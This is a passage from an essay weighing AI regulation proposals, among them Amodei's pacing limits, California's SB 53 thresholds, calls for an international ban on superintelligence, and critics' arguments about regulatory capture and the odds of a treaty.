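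The effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax look less costly, and people still supported the nudge. If AI policy works the same way, a modest law does the least harm when its supporters are frank about its limits. However, survey attitudes may not translate into votes in a legislature, and no one has run the equivalent experiment on AI.

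In his essay, Amodei writes that no one should rely on companies to regulate themselves and that the first waiting period is an experiment, but also that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. Lifland objects that Amodei barely mentions international coordination and so seems to imply that a slowdown within the United States could be enough. A reader who accepted that implication would have much less reason to support a treaty.

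Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He first understood Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to about 50, but revised this to 85 after the November essay. He says the only sensible course is to stop the car. He supposes that recursive self-improvement might take six more generations of Anthropic's models to reach the most dangerous level. With a 14-day wait for each generation, the total delay would be 12 weeks.

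This is a fair criticism of the 14 days as a safety measure, but small steps can also lead to bigger ones. Amodei supported disclosure laws in 2025, mandatory testing in June 2026 and a speed limit in November. In December, California's attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill for "speed limits" of their own (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026). So far, modest rules have not stopped people from asking for stronger ones. However, faster AI progress and the Hugging Face incident may explain these calls better than the earlier rules do, and a speed limit is harder to pass than to propose. The evidence seems to favour regulation that builds the means of enforcing a halt, but it gives little reason to expect that disclosure rules will lead to a halt.

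### Who wants what

Supporters of an immediate ban think that regulating the race would let too much of it continue. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes this case in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Before the first nuclear test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they went ahead only after calculating that this was extremely unlikely. Browne argues that leading AI scientists have no such reassurance and are warning of the opposite. He wants Britain to prohibit the development of superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states for a global ban. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, likewise argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

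Browne's plan is itself a kind of staged introduction, starting with one country's law. It would directly affect Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, but Google could move the work to the United States.

Several of the companies that pacing laws would slow down support such laws. On the day Amodei published the five principles, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, which would require companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. VandeHei and Allen report that Hassabis backed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Amodei, Hassabis and Altman had disagreed over the summer about who should be in charge. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, Hassabis an industry-funded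 standards body under federal supervision, and Altman an international forum led by the United States.

David Sacks calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture. He argues that assessments, audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a large company with one family of models can afford but a small firm with many custom models cannot. This would be a strong objection to a law that covered every company, but SB 53 places most of its duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and Amodei's proposals are for frontier companies. A careful law could therefore avoid most of the problem.

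However, exempting small developers could also exempt dangerous models. If the computation needed to train a given model keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 10²⁵ in two years. Its developer would then be well below California's threshold, although the model would be just as dangerous. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting in January 2027, but lowering the threshold would also cover the small firms that Sacks wants to protect.

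Karpf also distrusts rules written by the industry but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks a few unregulated companies racing for customers and investment are likely to produce the worst outcomes, and that regulation can change this by changing what is profitable. He objects to letting the companies police themselves. Voters' anger at AI companies may help his case for regulation, but it could also hurt any proposal from a chief executive. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that AI leaders have become a political liability in Washington. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for the five principles outside Anthropic.

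Others think ordinary regulation is enough, at least for now. Brookings describes California's approach as starting with transparency and building evidence for later rules, without freezing a technology that could bring great scientific and economic benefits. This makes sense to anyone who thinks the risk is low. If the risk without an agreement is 5% instead of 45%, and a treaty would remove the same share of it, a 5% chance of a treaty reduces the expected risk by only about 0.2 percentage points, while a halt would sacrifice just as many benefits.

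Carlsmith suggests asking people who hold this view what they would support if they came to believe the danger was real. Someone who would then want a halt has a reason to favour rules that keep a halt possible, such as a register of large data centres, even if they think one will never be needed.
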